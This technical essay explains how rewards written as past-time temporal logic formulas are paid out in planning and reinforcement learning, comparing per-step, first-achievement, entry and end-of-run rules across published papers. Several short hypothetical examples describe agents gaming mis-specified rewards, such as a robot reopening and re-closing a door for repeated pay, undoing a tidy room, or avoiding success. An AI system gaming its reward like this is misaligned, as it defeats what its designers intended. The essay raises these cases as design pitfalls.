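# Repeated and misplaced rewards from formulas about the past

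## Formulas about the past as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and learns from a number, the reward, that it receives after each one. A planner faces the same kind of problem but computes what to do from a full description of it. In both cases, someone has to specify what earns reward. One option is a logical formula about everything that has happened so far, such as "there is coffee on the desk, and somebody asked for it earlier". Such a formula separates good courses of events from the rest, but it does not specify when to give the reward. Designers have given it at every step where the formula is true, only at the first such step, only at the end of the run, or even before the behaviour is complete. The best behaviour under one of these rules can be a poor one under another.

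Both fields usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the world can be in), actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function attaches a number to each state. A policy picks an action in every state. Since one policy can have lucky and unlucky runs, its value is an average over runs, and later rewards count for less:

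V(policy) = expected value of R₀ + β R₁ + β² R₂ + β³ R₃ + …

Here Rᵢ is the reward at step i, and β is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ β < 1. If β = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now is worth 0.729 now. A reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an optimal policy will forgo much other reward to get it.

"Markov" means the current state holds all the information that matters. For rewards this is often false. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, mention a robot that should always close a door after it has been opened, and one that should bring coffee only following a request. Once the coffee is on the desk, the state can look the same whether or not anyone requested it. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, add a care robot whose patient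 should take a pill exactly once every eight hours, and goals that matter only the first time the agent achieves them. In all these cases the reward depends on the history, the finite sequence of states from the start of the run to the present. There are infinitely many possible histories, so the designer can't list their rewards in a table and needs a language for describing them.

### The four past operators

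*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) takes that language from temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with truth over time. An ordinary formula such as p ("the light is on") is true or false of a single state, while a past-time formula is true or false of a history, evaluated at its last state. Besides "and", "or" and "not", a past-time formula may contain four other operators. In the examples below, steps are numbered from 0.

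- Y f, "previously f": there is a previous state, and f was true there. If p runs false, true, false, then Y p runs false, false, true.
- O f, "once f": f has been true at some state so far, the present one included. If p runs false, true, false, then O p runs false, true, true.
- H f, "always so far f": f has been true at every state up to and including the present one. If p runs true, true, false, true, then H p runs true, true, false, false.
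- f S g, "f since g": g was true at some state so far, and f has been true at every state after that one. Let g be true at step 1 only and f at steps 2 and 4 only. Then f S g runs false, true, true, false, false. The gap in f at step 3 breaks it, and f coming back at step 4 does not repair it, because g has not happened again.

S is the least familiar of the four. In *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues use it to say that a task is done and that the agent has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination: "task done and (in clean area S decontaminated)". Only S and Y are strictly needed, because O f is short for "true S f" and H f for "not O not f".

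Operators can be nested. In *Tempus fugit*, a browser game that teaches this logic, a player lights runes turn by turn and may cast a spell only if its formula is true of the turns so far. The letters l, t, n and q stand for the four runes. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) describe a spell that requires "Y Y n and O (l and t) and q", which means that n was lit two turns ago, l and t were lit together at some time, and q is lit now. If the player lights l and t on the first turn, n on the second, and q on the third and fourth, the spell works on the fourth turn but not on the third, because n was not lit on the first.

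Y f is false at the first state of a run for every f, because there is no previous state. "Not Y p" is therefore true at the first state, while "Y not p" is false there. A designer who treats the two as interchangeable will get unexpected results in any run that begins with p already true, because "p and not Y p" counts that beginning as an arrival at p and "p and Y not p" does not. Some logicians also use a weak version of the operator that is true when there is no previous state, as *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) does. With the strict version, "not Y true" holds only at the first state, so it can mark the start of a run.

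These formulas can be evaluated one step at a time, using the current state and values from the previous step. O f is true now if f is true now or O f was true a step ago, that is, O f = f or Y(O f). Likewise, f S g = g or (f and Y(f S g)). *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) gives H f = f and Y(H f) as a convenience. Taken literally, this equation makes H f false at the first state, where Y is always false, and therefore at every later state. The correct equation uses the weak form of Y, giving H f = f and not Y(not H f). The error does not affect the paper's method, which computes H from S and "not" instead.

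The same paper gives a practical reason for looking backwards. A formula about the future requires considering all the ways the run might continue, whereas a past-time formula already has a definite truth value at each step, so a reward can follow immediately. (Thiébaux and colleagues nevertheless built a reward language from future operators, with a dollar sign to mark when the reward is given.) However, no past-time formula is true of exactly those histories that consist of an even number of p-states, and none can compare the number of steps to the left with the number to the right. Thiébaux and colleagues decline to guess how much these limits matter for planning. Brafman and colleagues thought the restriction worth removing and used a richer logic with regular expressions, which handles the even-number case.

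### The sum rule

A reward formula (f : r) pairs a formula f with a number r. A designer normally writes several, and the reward for a history is the sum of the numbers whose formulas it satisfies:

R(history) = sum of r over all pairs (f : r) such that the history satisfies f

Attaching values to temporal formulas comes from the 1996 paper by Bacchus and colleagues. Thiébaux and colleagues and Brafman and colleagues both define the reward at a step as the sum of the values of the formulas satisfied there. Suppose the list is (coffee and O request : 5), (spill : −2) and (H quiet : 1). Somebody asked for coffee, the robot dropped a tray on the way, and now it arrives with the cup and spills some. The history satisfies the first two formulas but not the third, so the reward at this step is 5 − 2 = 3.

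When several formulas are true at the same step, their rewards add up. With (p : 1) and (O p : 1) on the list, the agent receives 2 at every step where p is true, since p implies O p. A designer who wants the agent to receive only one of these rewards at a time has to write the formulas so that they are never true together.

The sum is also recomputed at each step, for the history up to that step, so if f is true at twenty steps of a run, r enters the discounted total twenty times. To reduce this repetition, the designer can choose a formula that is true at fewer steps or apply the rule only to the complete run, a case that Brafman and colleagues treat separately.

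### Persistent and recurring formulas

How often r is added to the total depends on whether the formula stays true once it has become true. A persistent formula, such as O p, stays true for ever, while a recurring formula, such as p itself, can turn false and become true again. The table shows four formulas over a six-step history in which p is true at steps 1, 2 and 4.

| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
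|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | false | true | true | false | true | false |
| O p | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| p and not Y p | false | true | false | false | true | false |
| p and not Y O p | false | true | false | false | false | false |

"p and not Y p" is true at the steps where p turns from false to true. "p and not Y O p" is true only at the first step where p holds, so it can be true only once in a run. If each formula carries a reward of 1 under the sum rule, an agent with this history collects 3 for p, 5 for O p, 2 for "p and not Y p" and 1 for "p and not Y O p". With discounting at β = 0.9, the totals are about 2.37, 3.69, 1.56 and 0.90. If the run continued forever without another p, the discounted total for O p would rise to 9 and the other three would not change.

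Both constructions work for any formula f in place of p. When f is persistent, they are equivalent, because f becomes true only once and "f and not Y f" already picks out the first time. When f is recurring, the designer has to choose between them. Some formulas are neither persistent nor recurring, such as H p, which can start out true but stays false once it has turned false.

A formula can also be persistent in only one of its parts. "Coffee and O request" is a recurring formula, since coffee can be present at some steps and absent at others, but "O request" is persistent. After a single request, every later cup satisfies the formula, whether or not anyone wants it. Thiébaux and colleagues distinguish this from rewarding only the first cup after each request, which can be written with S as "coffee and Y(no coffee S request)". This formula requires that, as of the previous step, there had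 been a request and no coffee since, so a cup that stays on the desk does not count a second time. For a goal that must follow its command immediately, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use the simpler "goal and Y command", which checks for the command only at the previous step.

### A two-state process and its tracker

Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate history-dependent reward with a small process. Every run starts in state s0, where p is false and the agent chooses between two actions. Action a takes it to s1 with probability 0.1 and leaves it in s0 with probability 0.9; for action b, both probabilities are 0.5. In s1, p is true, and the agent can either stay or return to s0, with certainty in both cases. An agent that always picks a in s0 needs ten steps on average to reach s1, and one that always picks b needs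 two. Five attempts fail to reach s1 in about 59% of runs with a and about 3% with b. Whether the agent should hurry to s1, and whether it should stay there, depends on the reward rule.

Now suppose the agent should receive a reward only the first time p is true. The state s1 does not carry enough information, because a first visit and a fifth visit look alike. The solution is to add a tracker state, which is extra memory that records the facts about the past that the formula depends on. Here one bit is enough, recording whether p was true at any earlier step, which is Y O p. It starts at "no", switches to "yes" one step after p first holds, and never switches back. (If it switched on arrival, first and later visits would again look the same.) The process now has four states, s0 and s1 each with the bit at "no" or "yes", and only s1 with "no" gets the reward. This is an ordinary Markov decision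 process, so the standard algorithms work on it, and any policy for it has the same value as the matching history-dependent policy in the original. For longer formulas, De Giacomo and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that one bit for each Y and each S is enough, with O and H counted as forms of S. The number of bits therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the formula, but n bits can mean up to 2ⁿ copies of every original state, and a formula about what was true exactly k steps ago does need k bits. Learning agents need this memory as much as planners do. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes an agent that navigates a small world modelled on the game Minecraft by looking at images. The current image shows which item the agent is standing on but not which items it visited before, so the agent has to keep the tracker state along with what it sees.

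## Paying at every step where the formula holds

If a designer applies the sum rule afresh at each step and adds nothing else, the agent receives r at every step whose history satisfies f. The rule comes from planning research, where Bacchus and colleagues were interested in "process-oriented" problems. In these, the agent answers requests or maintains a system indefinitely, so there is no moment of completion to reward. If a house should stay warm, two hours of warmth are worth about twice as much as one. An agent with (warm : 1) receives 1 at every warm step, so its total reward tracks what the owner wants. Penalties work the same way. With (puddle : −2), the agent loses 2 at every step until it wipes the puddle up, so it does better to wipe it up early.

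The rule also applies to every formula in the same way. A designer doesn't have to label one formula a goal and another a standing condition, because a formula's truth value at a step determines whether the agent receives r there. Bacchus and colleagues recommend temporal logic because a designer can build complicated specifications out of simple ones, each with an exact meaning however long it gets. The reward is equally exact under this rule, because anyone who can evaluate the formulas can compute it without a record of earlier rewards.

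Under the sum rule, the formulas are also independent, so adding (quiet : 1) to a list doesn't change what the agent earns for coffee. Summing rewards is a separate choice from giving them at every step. In 1997, Bacchus and colleagues instead put the formulas into a decision tree, where each branching point tests a formula and each leaf holds a number. Only one leaf applies at any step, so rewards for p and O p can't add up unless the designer writes the sum into a leaf. However, adding a formula may require a new test on many branches. The planner still consults the tree at every step, so a formula that stays true keeps earning rewards, as it does under the sum rule.

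### What the agent is free to do

The simplest rewardable behaviour that Thiébaux and colleagues list is (p : r), where p is an ordinary condition on the current state. The agent may leave the states where p holds and return as often as it likes. It misses r for each step away and gets no bonus for returning.

With (O p : r), the agent collects r at the first p and at every step from then on. Nothing it does after that first p, including undoing p, affects this part of its reward. Only how soon p happens matters, because each step of delay means one fewer reward. This suits an achievement whose benefit lasts whatever comes later. It suits a new bridge less well, because O opened stays true even after the bridge has collapsed and no longer saves people time. "No collapse S opened" would stop the rewards at the collapse.

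A small planning problem in the same paper shows this freedom in an optimal plan. Both p and q start out false, and the agent earns a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier. As long as p is false, action a makes p and q true with probability 0.8 each, independently. Action b makes only q true, also with probability 0.8, and works only while both are false. Nothing ever makes p or q false again. The danger is getting p without q, because then no action can produce q and the reward is out of reach for good. So the best policy is to use b until q is true, then a until p is true, and after that to "apply a or b indifferently forever" while the rewards come in. (This holds for β above roughly 0.86. A more impatient agent does better by gambling on a at the start, which produces both at once with probability 0.64.)

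A designer who wants an agent to maintain p can reward either p or H p, and the two differ after the first lapse. With (H p : r), the agent receives r at each step until p first fails and never again after that, so it has no reason to restore p. This is appropriate for a sealed sample or a vaccine that must stay cold, because a single lapse ruins it. It is a bad choice for keeping a house warm, because the owner wants the heating back on after a power cut.

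Rewards for responding to commands are harder to specify. Thiébaux and colleagues offer (f and O c : r) for cases where the agent should earn r at every step where f is true, starting from the first command c. The formula "coffee and O request" follows this pattern, so after one request on Monday, the agent still earns r for a cup on Thursday, and it keeps earning r while a cup goes cold. From the first command on, (f and O c : r) gives the same reward as (f : r), and the agent can ignore every later command.

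That is fine if the command switches on a standing service, such as lighting a corridor once a ward has opened. If each command is an order for one delivery, the designer needs a formula that uses the command up. Between these two cases, a command can expire or be cancelled. Thiébaux and colleagues let a command expire by requiring that c was true at one of the last k steps, so a single command supports at most k rewards and a new one renews the period. A designer could allow cancellation with "f and (no cancellation S c)", which keeps the command in force until somebody cancels it.

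Writing such conditions takes care, even for experts. The literature contains three conflicting versions of one behaviour on the list, rewarding f at most once every k steps. Thiébaux and colleagues require f now and "not f" at each of the last k steps. Since Y is false when there is no earlier state, this gives no reward during the first k steps of a run. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) instead requires that f be true now and not at any of the last k steps, so f can be rewarded from the first step. The paper also gives a regular expression, a pattern that the whole history has to match, with at least k steps of "not f" between any two occurrences of f. One occurrence that comes too early breaks this pattern permanently. If k = 2 and f is true at steps 1, 2 and 5, the first version rewards step 5 only, the second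 rewards steps 1 and 5, and the third rewards step 1 only. A designer might not expect that, under all three versions, an agent that keeps f true without a break is rewarded at most once, because it has to let f lapse before it can be rewarded again, which makes sense for taking a pill but not for keeping a lamp lit.

### Payment by automaton

In the same 2017 paper, Brafman and colleagues extended per-step rewards to logics whose formulas refer to the future. A formula such as "eventually p" normally describes a complete run from its first state. They instead evaluate it on every partial history, as if the run had ended there. "Eventually p" is then true at a step exactly when p has happened by that step, so it is equivalent to O p. "Every coffee request is eventually served" is true whenever no request is outstanding, so the agent receives r at each such step, even if nobody ever requests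 coffee.

Brafman and colleagues compute the reward by translating each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the history one step at a time. The automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. The reward at each step is the sum of the rewards r of all formulas whose automata are in an accepting state. For past-time formulas, they replace each past operator with its forward-looking mirror image, build the automaton for the result, and then reverse its arrows and swap its initial and final states. A standard procedure makes the reversed automaton deterministic again.

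The automaton for O p has two states, "not yet" and "seen". It starts in "not yet", which isn't accepting, and stays there until it reads a state with p. It then moves to "seen", which is accepting, and never leaves. Suppose it runs alongside the two-state process in which p is true only in s1. When the agent first arrives in s1, the automaton moves to "seen" and the agent receives r. The agent then receives r again at every step, whether it stays in s1 or goes back to s0, because the automaton remains in "seen". With r = 1 and β = 0.9, the discounted rewards from the first arrival onward total 10 either way. The automaton for plain p differs only in that reading a state without p sends it from "seen" back to "not yet", so the agent has to stay in s1 to keep receiving r.

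Three states are enough for the automaton for "f and O c": no command has come, a command has come and f is currently false, and a command has come and f is currently true. Only the last state is accepting. The automaton leaves the first state at the first command and never returns. It then moves between the other two as f changes, and further commands have no effect.

This construction makes the independence of formulas precise. Each formula has its own automaton, and the planner works with the state of the world plus one component per formula. Adding a formula adds one component and leaves the others unchanged. In the 2018 version, Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as it can be, no two states of the combined tracker are interchangeable. This is because the planner must track which formulas are satisfied, not just whether any are, to assign the right rewards.

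Their definition allows β = 1, meaning no discounting, which causes a problem for persistent formulas. On an endless run, any policy with some chance of reaching p then has an infinite expected total reward from (O p : 1), so the definition can't rank a policy that reaches p in two steps above one that needs a thousand. Rewarding a persistent formula at every step therefore requires either β below 1 or runs of limited length.

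The rule then moved from planning to learning. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes its title from Star Wars, where a restraining bolt limits what a droid can do. In the paper, the bolt is a separate component attached to a learning agent. It observes features of the world that the agent may be unable to see, evaluates formulas about them and adds rewards to the agent's own. At a party, for example, a serving robot might detect only where the drinks and the guests are, while the bolt also has access to the guests' ages and what each has had. The bolt rewards serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. It passes the current state of each formula's automaton to the agent, so that the agent can act differently at different stages. The formulas are "continuously evaluated on the (partial) trace produced so far",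 and at each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus r for every automaton in an accepting state.

In the 2018 definition, the automaton reads the state in which the agent acts. The 2019 definition changes this to the state in which the agent arrives. Taken literally, the later version never reads the starting state, so O p goes unrewarded if p is true only there.

The experiments in the restraining-bolt paper are weaker evidence for rewarding every step where the formula holds than the definitions suggest. In one experiment, the bolt rewarded an agent playing the video game Breakout for clearing the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could also shoot learned this on a grid of 4 by 6 bricks in five minutes of training. But the software restarted the episode as soon as the automaton reached a state where the formula was satisfied. The agent could therefore receive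 r only once per episode, and it is unknown what it would have done if the reward had continued. The restart also loses part of what some formulas mean. "Exactly one drink" becomes true with the first drink and false with the second. If the episode ends at the first, the agent never experiences the loss of reward that a second would cause.

### Does "p has happened" mean one payment?

A designer who writes "p has happened" next to a number usually means a single reward, just as people pay a courier once for a delivery. If the agent instead receives the reward r at every step where O p holds, its total discounted reward for p on an endless run is 10 times r with a discount factor of β = 0.9, and 1,000 times r with β = 0.999, the value in the restraining-bolt experiments. A designer who changes the discount factor to help the agent learn therefore also changes what p is worth relative to any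 one-off reward on the list.

Defenders of the rule can reply that anyone who wants a single reward should write the first-time formula, "p and not Y O p". The published lists have separate entries for rewarding only the first state where the goal holds and for rewarding every state from then on, so the difference was known and the choice was left to the designer.

A better argument for the rule is that the conversion works in only one direction. If the rule gives a reward at every step where a formula holds, a designer can still get a single reward by choosing a different formula, or a reward at the end of the run by adding a marker that is true only there. If the rule instead rewarded each formula only once, a list of ten formulas could produce at most ten rewards, however long the run, and no finite list could express (warm : 1). This seems a good reason to make per-step reward the basic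 rule of a reward language.

O p is still risky to write. It is shorter than the formula for the first time p holds, it reads like the English sentence the designer had in mind, and the two formulas behave identically in any test that stops at the first success.

### Systems from 2026

Recent systems still define reward step by step. In *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), the agent's reward "at each time step depends on whether a formula is satisfied". Designers can use arithmetic conditions in the formula, such as a car being within 0.03 units of a given point, instead of simple true-or-false facts. In one task, a simulated car must pass a checkpoint and then reach a goal position in a car park. The formula is a chain of "eventually" conditions, so it is persistent, and its automaton never leaves the accepting state once it reaches it.

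The car's total reward then depends on when the episode ends. Olivieri and colleagues call accepting states "terminal" but do not state whether reaching one stops the episode. Episodes in this task last up to 200 steps. If one runs to the limit, a car that reaches the goal at step 100 collects the reward 100 times, even if it drives away at once. The main results don't show whether this happens, because they report only the share of episodes in which the car reaches the goal in time.

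Part of the training method rewards arrival. It uses hindsight experience replay (the HER of the title), in which the agent learns from a failed attempt by treating the place where it ended up as the goal. The method also needs a definition of the real goal, and Olivieri and colleagues use the situation that triggers the automaton's move into acceptance. Once the automaton has moved, that situation is over and the goal test fails. The task definition and the goal test in training therefore assign rewards by different rules.

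*DeepDFA* assigns a number to every automaton state, and the reward at each step is the number assigned to the current state. Under this equation, the agent receives the number again for each step the automaton stays in that state, although the accompanying text says the numbers are "used to reward the agent upon reaching specific automaton states", which sounds like a reward only on arrival. Other designers put the numbers on the automaton's arrows, so that an arrow into the accepting state can carry a reward that is absent from the arrow looping from that state back to itself. With numbers on states, giving the reward only once requires an additional state that the automaton leaves after one step.

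Apart from upkeep, frequent rewards help the system's agent learn what its images show. The agent has the automaton but must learn which image shows the pickaxe and which the lava. It learns this by predicting the reward at every step and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. For a recurring formula, a reward at every step shows whether the formula still holds. If the reward came only when the formula became true, the agent would have to guess when it had stopped being true.

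## Paying only for the first achievement

Some goals lose their value once the agent has met them. An elevator gains nothing by bringing the same passenger to the right floor a second time, and a rescue robot needs to find each survivor only once. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney, 2013) refers to the first achievement of a goal "which becomes irrelevant afterwards". *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Gretton) begins a list of common rewarding behaviours with meeting an objective "once and only once". When only the first achievement is rewarded, the agent receives r at the first step where the formula holds and nothing for that formula at any other step.

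In their 2006 paper, Thiébaux and colleagues apply this rule to an elevator, giving a reward of 50 the first time each passenger reaches their floor. Suppose a trip to a flooded basement carries a penalty of 60. With a single reward per passenger, the elevator shouldn't make the trip for one person. If the reward were repeated at every step after the arrival, the total would exceed the penalty by the second step, and the values would no longer reflect how much the designer cares about delivering a passenger compared with keeping the elevator dry.

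### What each operator contributes

The formula "p and not Y O p" picks out the first p because "not Y O p" is true only as long as p has no earlier occurrence. Small changes break it. Without the Y, "p and not O p" can never be true, because p being true now makes O p true as well. Without the O, "p and not Y p" gives the agent a reward on every return to p. Writing H in place of O does more damage than one might expect. Among the steps where p is true, "p and not Y H p" leaves out only those that follow an unbroken stretch of p from the start of the run. If p starts out false there is no such stretch, and the agent earns r at every step where p is true. The appendix to the 2017 paper by Brafman and colleagues gives this formula for rewarding only the first state where a goal holds, although the main text has the correct one. The regular expression next to it in the appendix is right: any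 number of steps without p, then one step with p, then the end of the history so far. (In the dollar logic of Thiébaux and colleagues, the same behaviour is "not p until (p and $)".)

For the elevator, Thiébaux and colleagues write "served and Y H not served", meaning that the passenger has arrived now and had not arrived at any earlier step. Since Y is false at the first state, this formula gives no reward for a passenger who starts at the destination, whereas "served and not Y O served" does. No passenger starts out served in their problem, so the two formulas give the same rewards.

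*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an obvious formula rewards the same achievement repeatedly. A care robot should receive 100 for ensuring that a patient takes medication after lunch. The formula is true of a history if the patient has taken medication and took none before lunch. Once true, it stays true. If the patient takes the pill at step 4 of a run with steps 0 to 9, the robot receives the reward six times, for a total of 600 before discounting. To reward only the first occurrence, Camacho and colleagues add the condition that the medication step is the last step of the history so far. With past operators, the result is "medication and not Y O medication and O lunch", which gives the robot 100.

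The stated aim is daily medication, but neither formula mentions days. In a week-long run, the robot with the corrected formula earns 100 on Monday and nothing from Tuesday to Sunday. If it gives Monday's pill before lunch, it can't earn anything all week, because the first pill was given at the wrong time. The formula fits the stated aim only if every run covers a single day. When a goal becomes worth achieving again, the designer needs a way to reset the formula.

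### One reward per command

A command can limit the reward to the first achievement. Let C be the command and G the goal. The formula "G and Y(not G S C)" gives the agent r for the first G after each command. It generalizes the earlier formula for the first cup after each request. The part in brackets becomes true when the command is given and stays true until G happens, so the first G earns the reward and any later G earns nothing until the next command. In the table, somebody orders coffee at steps 1 and 5, and there is coffee on the desk at steps 3, 4 and 7.

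| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | – | true | – | – | – | true | – | – | – |
| G | – | – | – | true | true | – | – | true | – |
| not G S C | – | true | true | – | – | true | true | – | – |
| Y(not G S C) | – | – | true | true | – | – | true | true | – |
| G and Y(not G S C) | – | – | – | true | – | – | – | true | – |

The robot earns r at steps 3 and 7. It earns nothing at step 4, although the cup is still there, because the order closed at step 3. "G and not Y O G" would give a reward at step 3 only, and "G and O C" would give one at steps 3, 4 and 7.

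The formula doesn't count orders, so if two people ask for coffee before the robot brings any, the first cup closes both orders and earns a single r. A designer who knows there will never be more than, say, three open orders can write a longer formula that tracks them. Without such a limit, no past-time formula can track the orders, because it would have to compare two numbers that can grow forever.

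The robot can also earn a new reward for an old cup. Suppose the second order comes at step 4, while the first cup is on the desk, and the cup is still there at step 5. The command makes "not G S C" true at step 4 even if G is true then. At step 5, G is true and an order was open one step ago, so the robot earns r without having moved. To prevent this, the designer can replace G throughout with "G and not Y G", which is true only at the step when a cup arrives. The robot then earns nothing for the old cup, and the order stays open until it brings a fresh one.

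Published translations of this behaviour also differ in how they reward quick service. Alongside the past-time formula, Brafman and colleagues give a regular expression that requires at least one step without G between the command and the goal. A robot that delivers at the next step earns r under the formula and nothing under the expression. Their version with a deadline combines three conditions: G now, C at one of the last k steps, and "not G S C", this time without the Y. Since G is true now, "not G S C" can hold only if a new command arrives at this step, so an ordinary delivery within the deadline earns nothing unless the Y is restored.

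### In the formula, on entry or by ending the run

So far, the reward rule has given the agent r at every step where the formula holds, so the formula itself has had to limit the reward to one step. A designer can instead keep the simple formula and change the rule. Under entry payment, the agent receives r each time f turns from false to true.

To reward only the first achievement, an automaton can give the reward on transitions that lead into an accepting state. Researchers call an automaton with rewards on its transitions a reward machine. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) attaches a number to each ordered pair of machine states. *Skill Machines* (2022) translates temporal formulas into machines "with rewards of 1 for accepting transitions and 0 otherwise". If the loop from an accepting state to itself counts as an accepting transition, the agent receives 1 at every step after the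 first success. Otherwise, it receives the reward only on entering the accepting state.

Entry payment and first-achievement payment always give the same reward for a persistent formula, since the formula becomes true only once. They can differ for a recurring formula. For example, if a robot has a reward for "the door is closed", first-achievement payment gives it r only the first time it closes the door. Entry payment gives it r every time, so the robot can earn more by opening the door and closing it again.

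Entry payment has a further complication when a formula's automaton has several accepting states. The automaton for "the light is on or the alarm has sounded" has two. It is in the first while the light is on and the alarm has never sounded, and it leaves that state if the light goes off. Once the alarm has sounded, it stays in the second. If the alarm sounds while the light is on, the automaton moves from the first to the second, although the formula was already true. Putting r on every arrow into a new accepting state would reward this move, which the definition of entry payment doesn't allow. Persistent formulas avoid this problem because the smallest automaton for such a formula has only one accepting state.

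The designer can also end the run at the first success. *Reward Machines* (2020) has an example in which a robot should bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The last arrow carries a reward of 1 and leads to a terminal state, where the run ends. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines its machines the same way. Even a recurring formula then produces only one reward, since there are no later steps.

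Ending the run at the first achievement is simple when the task is the only thing that matters, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid success when there are other rewards. Suppose a robot receives 1 at every step where the house is warm and 5 for delivering coffee, with β = 0.9. If the house stays warm forever, the warmth is worth 10. If delivering coffee ends the run, a robot that delivers now gets 5 + 1 = 6, so its best policy is never to deliver. If the run continues and only the first delivery is rewarded, delivering now is worth 5 + 10 = 15.

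The run also can't end at the first success if there are several one-off goals. The elevator has to continue until the last passenger arrives, so it needs another way to avoid earning the first passenger's 50 again. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* describes a task with three subgoals in a fixed order, where the machine's state provides the "memory of which subgoals have been completed". Ending the run therefore removes the need for memory only in the simplest tasks. For a list of several rewards, it seems better to write the limit into the formula, since this doesn't change the other rewards or the length of the run.

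### At most once every k steps

Some goals become worth rewarding again with time, without any command. The two past-time formulas already described reward f at most once every k steps. They differ only at the start of a run, where the formula from Thiébaux and colleagues gives no reward in the first k states and the one from Brafman and colleagues can give one immediately.

In both versions, the clock restarts whenever f is true, even if the agent receives no reward at that step. For k = 2, the table compares both versions with a clock that restarts only when the agent receives a reward.

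| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | true | – | – | true | true | – | true | – | – | true |
| Thiébaux and colleagues | – | – | – | r | – | – | – | – | – | r |
| Brafman and colleagues | r | – | – | r | – | – | – | – | – | r |
| clock from the last reward | r | – | – | r | – | – | r | – | – | r |

At step 6, the last reward was three steps ago, but f was also true at step 4, so neither published formula gives a reward. Under either formula, the fastest way to earn rewards is to keep f false for k steps, make it true for one step and repeat, which earns r every k + 1 steps. An agent that always makes f true again slightly too early earns r at most once, as does one that keeps f true throughout.

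This is right for some goals, such as taking a pill, where an extra dose should postpone the next one. But the designer has to choose k carefully. With one step per hour and k = 8, if a patient takes pills at hours 0 and 8, the robot gets no reward for the second pill, because the last eight steps still include hour 0. To reward a pill every eight hours, k has to be 7. If the patient then takes an extra pill at hour 4, the next reward comes at hour 12 or later.

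When a robot checks a stove, by contrast, one check an hour is enough and further checks do no harm, so an extra check shouldn't make the robot lose its next reward. Here the designer wants to time the wait from the last reward, which no past-time formula can express. Suppose that k = 1 and f is true throughout. The robot should then earn r at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, that is, after every history with an odd number of states. Gretton proves that past-time formulas can describe only "noncounting" sets of histories. In such a set, once a pattern has repeated often enough, one more repetition doesn't change whether the history belongs. The set of odd-length histories isn't noncounting, because adding one more state always changes whether a history belongs. An automaton can do the task with one state for "ready" and k states for the steps of the wait.

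### After the first reward

A common complaint about rewarding only the first achievement of p is that the agent has no reason to keep p true. A robot rewarded for tidying a room can knock everything over at the next step and keep its reward. It can also get the full reward for a success that lasts one step, such as putting a cup on the desk and immediately taking it back.

Defenders can reply that a goal is still relevant if its upkeep matters, so the designer should reward the upkeep too. With (tidy and not Y O tidy : 10) and (tidy : 1) on the list, the robot receives 10 for the first success and 1 for every tidy step, and the designer can set the two numbers separately. The designer can also avoid rewarding brief successes by defining the goal more strictly. Let g stand for "tidy and Y tidy and Y Y tidy", which is true when the room has been tidy for three steps in a row. The formula "g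 and not Y O g" then gives a single reward, the first time g is true.

The reply works only if the designer notices what the one-off formula leaves out, which also includes harm from repetition. Thiébaux and colleagues want to penalise their care robot if the patient takes a second pill too soon, but rewarding only the first pill leaves the second unrewarded, not penalised. If a second occurrence is harmful, the list needs a penalty such as (pill and Y O pill : −5).

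### When the learner lacks the tracker bit

Another objection is that a learner can misjudge a reward given only once. In the two-state process, the agent earns 1 for its first visit to s1 and nothing for later visits. Suppose a learner observes only whether it is in s0 or s1, and estimates the reward in each state by averaging its rewards there. If it spends 20 steps of an episode in s1, it records one reward of 1 and nineteen of 0, for an average of 0.05. If it leaves after one step and stays away, the average is 1. The estimate therefore depends on the learner's behavior as much as on the state. A learner that estimates 0.05 might choose a one-off reward of 0.2 elsewhere, although its first visit to s1 would earn five times as much.

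To such a learner, the reward seems to disappear without cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot rewarded for serving coffee that someone has requested and not yet received. This reward looks just as erratic if the state records only current requests and deliveries.

If the designer knows the formula, the remedy is easy to implement, because the tracker bit for Y O p makes the reward in s1 entirely predictable. Bacchus and colleagues showed in 1997 that the update of such a bit doesn't depend on the agent's action, so a few lines of code outside the learner can maintain it. The formula for one reward per command also needs a single bit, which records whether a command is open. A limit of one reward every k steps needs a count, up to k, of the steps since f was last true.

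A learner that isn't given the formula has to work out from experience what to remember. Gaon and Brafman combine two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and R-max, with methods that infer an automaton from recorded histories. They prove that some of the resulting algorithms converge to an optimal policy in the limit. A learner can therefore learn to act optimally despite the missing bit, although a guarantee in the limit doesn't establish how much training a particular task will take.

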